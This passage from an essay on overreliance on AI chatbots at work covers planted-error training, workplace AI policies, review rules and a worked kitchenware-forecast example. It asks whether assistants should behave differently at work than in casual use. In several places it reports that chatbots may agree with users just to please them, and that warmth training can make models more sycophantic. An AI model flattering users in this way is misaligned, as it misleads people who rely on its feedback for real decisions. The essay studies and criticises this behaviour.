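A statistical model in the same paper seems to contradict this. In that model, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of accurate feedback compared with people who did neither exercise. The model also implies that people did better on tasks with planted errors, but the raw results show they did worse. Both discrepancies would make sense if the model had predicted inaccurate feedback instead. Looking for assumptions would then have cut the odds of a mistake by more than half, but only a reanalysis of the data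 could confirm this.

For the kitchenware forecast, the analyst doing this exercise might write "assumes that every large customer will order again" before opening the chatbot. But they should leave their preferred number out of the prompt, because the chatbot could agree with it just to please them.

### Practice and training

Practice on tasks with planted errors could correct misplaced trust by quickly showing people that a plausible answer was wrong, which rarely happens in private use. There is little direct evidence that this works with chatbots. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people created diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less.

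People can use an AI less without using it more selectively. If a company's training exercises contain far more errors than its real chatbot makes, staff may start to reject good answers. The company should therefore include plenty of correct answers in the exercises and tell staff how often the real chatbot fails.

Training could also teach people how to work with a chatbot. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded 77 people as they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot that gave some false information. Blanchard and colleagues report that people with lower overreliance read the task carefully, while those with higher overreliance often skipped this step and copied whole paragraphs. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task closely and to avoid overreliance, so an experiment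 would need to test whether teaching people to read the task first reduces their errors.

General courses in AI literacy (how AI works and how to use it) are less promising for reducing overreliance. The physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course and still followed wrong advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the role of a language model being trained scored about 7% higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group. But they scored no higher on recognising AI persuasion or its influence, the skill that matters most for someone who expects AI to agree with them.

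People with higher AI literacy may also start out trusting AI more. Biswas and colleagues found that these participants gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy before seeing it do anything. Blanchard and colleagues cite research that seems to conflict with this, in which people with lower literacy were more receptive to AI because it seemed magical. Both could be true, since a person can find AI less magical and still expect it to be accurate. Either way, a company can't assume that a course on what AI does well will make staff check it more.

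Prompting style probably needs its own training. For the master's thesis *Understanding Workplace AI Use*, Nguyen Xuan (2026) surveyed 97 employees at the Dutch technology company Nedap, interviewed seven and designed a "Prompt Coach" to help with unclear prompts. The survey and interviews help explain why employees might want such a tool, but they can't show whether it improves anyone's work. A simpler option is a form with fields for the data, the decision that depends on the answer and anything unusual. It would have reminded the kitchenware analyst to attach the order list.

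### Separate tools, policies and review rules

A separate work tool removes some of the cues that trigger private habits, and replacing the empty text box with a form removes another. Biswas and colleagues also suggest presenting different tasks separately so that people don't apply one general impression to all of them. No experiment appears to have tested whether a separate account makes people check more. It could also make them check less, since the German students and staff trusted their university's chatbot more than ChatGPT without good reason to think it was more accurate.

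Banning public chatbots may not keep private and professional use separate. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) argue that employees would probably get around a ban by using other tools that their employer has not vetted. They recommend clear policies and mandatory training instead.

A survey of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work, apparently conducted in early 2024, provides only modest evidence for policies. Participants answered eleven true-or-false questions about how ChatGPT handles data. They got only 36% right on average, with "unsure" counted as wrong, and 90% mistakenly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise personal information.

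The 103 people who reported an AI policy at work scored slightly higher on the knowledge questions than the other 121 (standardised coefficient 0.15). Given how much the scores varied, the difference is about 5 percentage points, or little more than half a question. Those who reported a policy also used ChatGPT for more purposes (0.23), a difference of roughly two-thirds of a purpose.

Nirschl and colleagues conclude that policies improve knowledge and encourage more varied use, but a survey taken at one time can't show that policies caused these differences. Employers who write policies may already have better-informed staff, and people who use ChatGPT for many things have more reason to find out whether a policy exists. To estimate the effect, researchers could introduce a policy in randomly chosen departments and test staff in all departments before and after. They would also have to measure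 whether staff check ChatGPT's answers, because the survey covered knowledge of privacy rules, and someone who protects client data may still accept a bad forecast.

Review rules require a person to compare certain AI answers with the source before anyone acts on them, however much people trust the AI. The case for them comes mainly from what happens when checking is optional. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026, even though such errors were well known by then. We can't tell how often lawyers failed to check, because we don't know how many filings used AI. The cases also don't show how many errors a rule would prevent.

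### A choice for one team

Suppose the kitchenware wholesaler has four people who review its financial forecasts with a chatbot that is right 99% of the time. The team has noticed four problems and considers a measure for each:

| What goes wrong | Habit that may contribute | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers expect the chatbot to spot a one-off order because it does so well at home | Trust | A short list of its known failures, with examples from past forecasts |
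| They paste in a forecast and ask if it looks right | Prompting style | A form that requires the order list and the purchase that depends on the forecast |
| They mention the number they hope for and treat approval as a check | Expected agreement | A note of the forecast's riskiest assumptions, written before they open the chatbot |
| They skip the order list on busy days | Trust, along with time pressure | A rule that a second person opens it for the 200 forecasts that depend on one customer |

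The team should adopt the review rule first, because it can catch an error whichever habit caused it. It costs $4,000 a year and saves $5,700 if the second person catches 95% of errors. The form and the list of failures take little time, so they are worth adding even though their benefits are uncertain. The team leaves out confidence scores, because the evidence for them is weak and reviewers might skip the order list when a score is high.

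Whether the note of assumptions is worth its cost is less clear. If each note takes five minutes, or $5 of a reviewer's time, writing one for each of the 200 forecasts costs $1,000 a year, so the notes must stop one additional error a year to pay for themselves. The chatbot makes about six errors a year in these forecasts. If the second person catches 95% of them, only 0.3 a year get through, which is too few for the notes to be worth the time. If that person is rushed and catches half, three get through, and the notes pay for themselves if they stop one of those.

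The team can find out by planting 20 errors over a year among the forecasts that go to second review. If reviewers catch 19, the team can do without the note. If they catch 10, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 70%, so the team should try the note and see whether they catch more. The team should also count how many sound forecasts reviewers reject. Someone needs to keep a list of the planted errors and correct any that reviewers miss before the purchasing manager orders stock.

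## Should an assistant behave differently at work?

There are good reasons for a chatbot to adjust its tone, length and level of detail for work, but the case for pointing out fewer mistakes in casual use is much weaker. A flaw that would change what the person does next is worth mentioning in either setting, partly because a chatbot often can't tell whether a task is for someone's job or a hobby.

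### One question about two documents

Suppose the kitchenware analyst asks the same chatbot "Does this forecast look right?" twice in one week. On Sunday, the analyst is asking about a household budget that shows $300 left over each month. The budget leaves out car insurance of $1,800 a year, so the real figure is $150. On Monday, the analyst is asking about a draft board report that forecasts spring sales of 13,650 pans, assuming the hotel chain will repeat its order. Without that order, the forecast is 9,450. Both times, the chatbot can see the records that reveal the mistake.

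A good reply could differ between the two days in several ways:

| What could vary | Household budget | Board report |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Chatty, perhaps with a joke | Plain enough for the analyst to forward |
| Length | Two or three sentences | A list of the main assumptions and their effect on the total |
| Unprompted criticism | Mentions the insurance, leaves the restaurant bills alone | Mentions the hotel order first, then the untested growth rate |
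| Working and uncertainty | One subtraction | The recalculation, the order lines it used and what it couldn't check |
| Memory | Recalls that the family is saving for a holiday | Uses earlier forecasts, ignores what the analyst once wrote about the boss |
| Accuracy | Finds the missing insurance | Finds the one-off order |

Accuracy can vary too, because a provider can run a stronger model on the board report or let it work longer. It is sensible to use more computing power where more money is at stake, but that doesn't justify giving the family a wrong answer that the chatbot could easily have corrected.

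Unprompted criticism is harder to classify. The restaurant bills are a matter of taste, and the analyst didn't ask about them. But the analyst did ask about the $300, and that figure is wrong without the insurance. Replying "Looks great!" would therefore change the answer as well as the tone. A workable test is whether the missing fact would change what a sensible person does next. Without it, the family might book a holiday it can't afford, and the purchasing manager might order 4,200 too many pans.

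### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), it covers both ChatGPT and the interface on which other companies build products, and it includes defaults for honesty and style. The same honesty defaults therefore apply whether an analyst is working on a household budget or a board report, and whichever of these products the analyst uses.

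In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and "faithfulness to human intent", according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that care, another of the values, includes following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style, which should now depend more on what users prefer, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The Spec now comes close to keeping the standard of honesty fixed while letting style vary.

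The Spec also ranks instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains that users can override some principles only by asking explicitly, while context alone can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines. A developer who wants a breezy message to relax the chatbot's tone without stopping it from mentioning the hotel order can make tone a guideline and require an explicit request to turn off criticism.

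In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to an overlooked consequence and can raise it, as with someone about to send an angry email, but the decision remains the user's. The chatbot should therefore mention the hotel order even if the analyst is plainly hoping for praise, and then let the analyst decide the number in the forecast. An August 2026 revision, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The assumption that the hotel order will repeat is one such premise.

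These are statements of intent. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's own admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes it as emphasising character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec consists mainly of principles and rules for action. The difference could matter in situations that no rule covers. A developer that relies on character would presumably expect the same candour in casual use as at work, since we don't usually call people honest if they are honest only at work. We would have to test the models, not just read the documents, to learn whether either approach produces more consistent behaviour.

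The products already vary by setting in ways that don't follow neatly from these principles. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can choose a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use, and several updates in early 2026 aimed to make the tone fit the conversation better. One of these updates also reduced unnecessary caveats. Fewer caveats are pleasant when someone asks for a recipe, but whether a caveat is unnecessary depends on what the person will do with the answer.

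OpenAI also varies its models by plan. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, on the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for Free and Go users and people who aren't signed in. It left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. People on the cheaper plans use ChatGPT mostly for private matters, so the update reached many of the conversations in which people might learn to expect praise. It may have missed some people who pay for their own subscription and use ChatGPT for work.

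ChatGPT now has separate Chat and Work products, and some models are available only in Work. Someone who opens Work has indicated that they are using it for work, so the system doesn't have to guess. It still has to guess when an analyst pastes the board report into Chat.

### Does manner change how much people rely on a chatbot?

Two recent experiments found little sign that a warm or personal manner makes people follow bad advice, though neither tested professional analysis. Such an effect would be a strong reason to prefer a sober assistant at work.

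In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget for a fictional city facing flooding. Participants first read an assessment in which experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an assistant that used GPT-5.4 and argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

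The researchers gave the assistant the same counterarguments for everyone but varied its manner. A warm version praised people's questions and used emoji. A "contextualised" version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Some participants got a version with both features, and others got one with neither.

The assistant with neither warmth nor contextualisation was the most persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less when the assistant had only one of these features. The assistant with both was about as persuasive as the one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the analogies diluted the arguments by adding about 21 words unrelated to the budget.

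The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to people's decisions. With each version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only about 290 people had approved it at first, so a comparison of the warm and neutral versions has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. A large effect of warmth is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The decision also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether warmth leads people into mistakes.

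The number of people who changed their minds at all may be the larger finding. A sober tone doesn't protect people from bad arguments, and an employer who removes the emoji from a chatbot shouldn't expect staff to check its answers more. Yazan and colleagues cite other research that supports this view. Explanations that matched people's own criteria for a decision made them agree with AI advice more often in two of three tasks, whereas a model that wrote in their own social dialect made them rely on it less. A chatbot's arguments may therefore matter more than how friendly it sounds.

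In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, an assistant that remembered earlier conversations did not detectably lead people to accept more impossible uses for a paperclip. It may have led them to accept more of the ten possible uses, by about half a suggestion on average. Accepting a possible use is correct, so this might have been an improvement, but the result was exploratory and needs repeating.

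After one session, both personalised groups also reported being less willing to act on the chatbot's suggestions than the control group did. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its instructions to personalise had changed its replies. The gap narrowed over the following days. A chatbot that conspicuously uses information about a new employee may similarly make that person less willing to take its advice, but only for a while.

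Memory seemed to affect what people told the chatbot. Personal disclosures rose in all three groups, and rose faster in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions, although how much people said they had shared didn't differ between groups. If someone uses one account for everything, a chatbot that remembers more from home has more private material that could turn up in an answer about work.

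Both experiments set the chatbot's manner through instructions. Developers can also train a model to be warm, and that may do more harm. According to Yazan and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training language models to show even superficial warmth can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The flood experiment couldn't detect these effects, because the researchers had fixed the assistant's arguments in advance. If the effects are real, a warm assistant might miss the hotel order more often, and the analyst couldn't tell from its tone.

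### Can a chatbot tell work from private life?

To behave differently at work, an assistant has to recognise when it is being used for work. The type of account is a poor clue, since many people do paid work in personal accounts. The wording of a message helps little when it is only "Does this look right?" An attached document is more informative, but a volunteer treasurer's report for a sports club looks like paid work, and a freelancer's expenses can look like household bills.

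Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Context Collapse*, interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada about how they use generative AI, and had most of them demonstrate it. They chose people in varied occupations who used AI often. One research project manager had asked ChatGPT to turn notes from an event into a four-page document, summarise reading for a master's degree, write a riddle for a Valentine's card and suggest replies in a family argument. Someone who saw only a line or two of some of these requests could think they came from any other participant's work or private life.

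A physician in the study kept personal and professional use more separate. The physician had trained a private assistant to be "very blunt and honest and funny", and it might open with "Yo, Captain" and the physician's surname. For hospital work, the physician used specialised tools, one to turn 20 or 30 pages of records into a timeline and another to look up evidence about a drug during ward rounds. The physician also specified the reader in each request, asking for patient instructions at a fifth- or eighth-grade reading level and formal, technical summaries for other doctors.

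The physician's private assistant shows that a casual chatbot can be blunt. An irreverent chatbot can be quicker than a polite one to call a forecast wrong. If habits carry over, someone who has used a blunt assistant for a year may expect criticism from an AI at work. A designer who treats every casual message as a request for gentleness would misjudge this user.

Even the physician mixed personal and professional use when it was convenient. The physician had stored hundreds of pages of personal writing in ChatGPT's memory, then had it answer interview questions for a department's Instagram page and changed very little in the answers. They sounded right because the personal writing was relevant. The same memory could do harm in a task that called for a different voice.

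Moss and colleagues use "context collapse" for the merging of settings that people would rather keep apart, and "context rot" for stored information that loses its relevance over time. A biologist in the study once told ChatGPT that a certain technique was best for one type of experiment. When he later asked for new ideas, it kept recommending that technique, apparently because of what he had told it. This resembles delayed sycophancy. If the analyst remarks in April that the hotel chain is a wonderful customer, the chatbot may treat the chain's orders as dependable the following January, and the analyst may mistake their own old opinion for independent advice.

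The new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz summarises it, tells GPT to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it, letting it override the details of the current request, or giving away private information. Moss and colleagues mention an Anthropic memory feature for teams that lets people declare which project or team a context belongs to. They also propose that stored information should expire, and that a chatbot should ask when it is unsure. For example, if a person who mentioned saving for a house deposit six months earlier requested investment advice, the chatbot would ask whether that was still the goal.

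For the forecast, the equivalent question is "Who will use this?" The user can answer in a few seconds, and the answer is more useful than any guess based on their account or tone.

A chatbot can still make mistakes when it recognises that a task is professional. A radiologist in the study sometimes got suggestions about childhood diseases for a middle-aged man and had to correct the chatbot. Moss and colleagues found that users do most of the work of keeping settings separate, by using separate threads or different tools for different purposes. A sample of 15 frequent users can show how settings get mixed up but not how often. No developer appears to have published how often its chatbot mistakes work for private use.

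### What a wrong guess costs

The error rate matters because the two kinds of mistake have very different prices. Take a "check" to mean an unprompted sentence in the reply that names the riskiest assumption or asks for missing data. Suppose a developer considers leaving out such checks in chats that its system judges to be casual. This pays only if:

casual chats judged casual × annoyance saved per chat > work chats judged casual × chance that the check would prevent an error × cost of that error

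Suppose personal accounts produce 1,000 requests for feedback, 700 casual and 300 for work. The system classifies 90% of each kind correctly, so it relaxes the checks in 630 casual chats and, by mistake, in 30 work chats. Reading an unwanted check costs a casual user 10 cents' worth of time and irritation. In a work chat, a check prevents a $1,000 error one time in a hundred, so it is worth $10 on average.

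| Assumptions | Annoyance saved | Cost of missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $63 | $300 |
| The system misjudges 2% of work chats, not 10% | $63 | $60 |
| An error at work costs $200, not $1,000 | $63 | $60 |
| An unwanted check costs 50 cents, not 10 | $315 | $300 |

Under the original assumptions, relaxing the checks loses nearly five times what it saves. A system that is right nine times out of ten isn't accurate enough here, because a missed error at work does so much more harm than an unwanted sentence at home. Each change in the table is substantial, yet makes relaxing the checks only barely worthwhile.

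The inequality overstates the case for relaxing checks because it leaves out errors in private life. If a check on a household budget prevents a $20 mistake one time in a hundred, it is worth 20 cents, twice the 10 cents of annoyance it causes. There would then be no reason to drop the check, even if the system could always tell private use from work.

It also leaves out carry-over. With perfect recognition, the developer would save $70 of annoyance across the 700 casual chats. But if people got used to unchecked answers at home and became less careful at work, one extra $1,000 error per 4,300 or so work chats would cancel the gain. No experiment so far could detect an effect that small, so a study of a few hundred people that finds no carry-over doesn't show that relaxed checks at home are harmless.

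Carry-over could also make people less careful at work. People who see a warning under every packing list may learn to skip warnings, including the one about the hotel order. Fewer warnings at home would then make the warnings at work more effective. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the warnings are worth reading.

### The case for the same behaviour everywhere

The simplest policy is for an assistant to behave the same way at work as in private use. The best argument for this is that few employees get much training in how to question an AI, and many get most of their practice in private use. If the chatbot shows its working and objects to weak assumptions there, people may come to expect this and notice when it is missing. The policy also doesn't require the assistant to guess the setting, so it can't drop its checks by mistaking a work chat for a casual one. And since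 people seem to discount the flattery they are used to, an assistant that is equally candid everywhere spares them from having to adjust how much they trust its praise when they start work.

However, most private chats are not training for anything. Someone who wants help with a birthday speech doesn't need a list of assumptions, and making every conversation slightly worse to improve a minority of them is a real drawback. The benefit is also uncertain, because the month-long ChatGPT trial suggests that what people learn in one kind of conversation may not carry over to others. People might also switch to a more agreeable product and form their habits there.

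Those who think an assistant should behave the same at work as in casual use can reply that the same behaviour need not produce the same amount of text. An assistant that always mentions a flaw that would change the user's decision will find no such flaw in most birthday speeches. This is a good reply, but it means that only the assistant's candour stays the same, while tone, length and detail can vary.

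### The case for full adaptation

At the other extreme, the assistant would adapt fully to the setting or the user, including in how much it criticises. Adults usually know better than a developer what they want from a conversation. The physician who asked for bluntness got a better assistant, and a person who has just lost a job may want an evening of encouragement before looking at the budget. Users can also have good reasons to switch off a check. An analyst who has already confirmed the hotel chain's next order doesn't need a reminder about it in every draft.

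People tend to choose an assistant's style in one setting and then use it in another. Someone might pick an encouraging style for private conversations in March, then paste in a board report in May with no reminder that the style still applies. People may also choose a chatbot because it makes them feel understood, not because its advice is better. And since many don't recognise flattery when they get it, they can hardly give informed consent to it.

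Narrower choices would answer much of this objection. A setting could apply to one project or expire after a few weeks, as Moss and colleagues suggest for stored information generally. A request for encouragement could change the tone of every answer but suspend criticism only in the conversation where the user asked for it. If other people then seemed likely to act on a document, the chatbot could ask. The sports club's treasurer might have to answer one unnecessary question, but if the chatbot stayed silent, the wholesaler could be left with 4,200 unsold pans.

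### The case for constant honesty and a variable manner

A middle course is to keep the important content of the answer the same in either setting and let everything else vary. The assistant may joke about the budget and write formally about the board report, but it still mentions the insurance when discussing the budget and the hotel order when discussing the report. The evidence on manner supports this at least weakly, because if warmth and personal references don't change reliance much, letting people choose them does little harm. This policy also does the least harm when the assistant misjudges the setting. An assistant that takes the board report for a private project would answer too casually and too briefly, but the analyst would still learn that the forecast is 4,200 pans too high.

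Critics can answer that manner and honesty can't be fully separated. A two-sentence reply has to leave things out, and a rule against needless caveats can lead an assistant to omit a necessary one. If training for warmth lowers accuracy, a user who turns up the warmth setting may be choosing a less accurate assistant without knowing it, even though nobody intended to relax the standard.

This objection doesn't refute the policy, but it means a developer has to test the policy instead of just declaring it. The developer could take a large set of forecasts, plant an error in half of them, and run them all under every style it offers, in both casual and formal wording. It would count how often the replies identify the error and how often they object to a sound forecast. Suppose replies in the neutral style identify 95% of the errors and replies in the warm style identify 88%. That gap might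 be chance with 100 flawed forecasts but would be clear with 1,000, and the developer should then fix the warm style or tell users that it misses more errors.

On present evidence, the best default is for an assistant to be equally honest in casual and professional use. This default depends least on how strongly habits carry over and how reliably a chatbot can recognise work, neither of which anyone has measured well. Users can still ask for bluntness, as the physician did, or dismiss a warning after reading it. A company doesn't have to wait for developers to publish test results. The wholesaler could run old forecasts with known outcomes through each style its staff use, and see in which styles the chatbot catches the hotel order.
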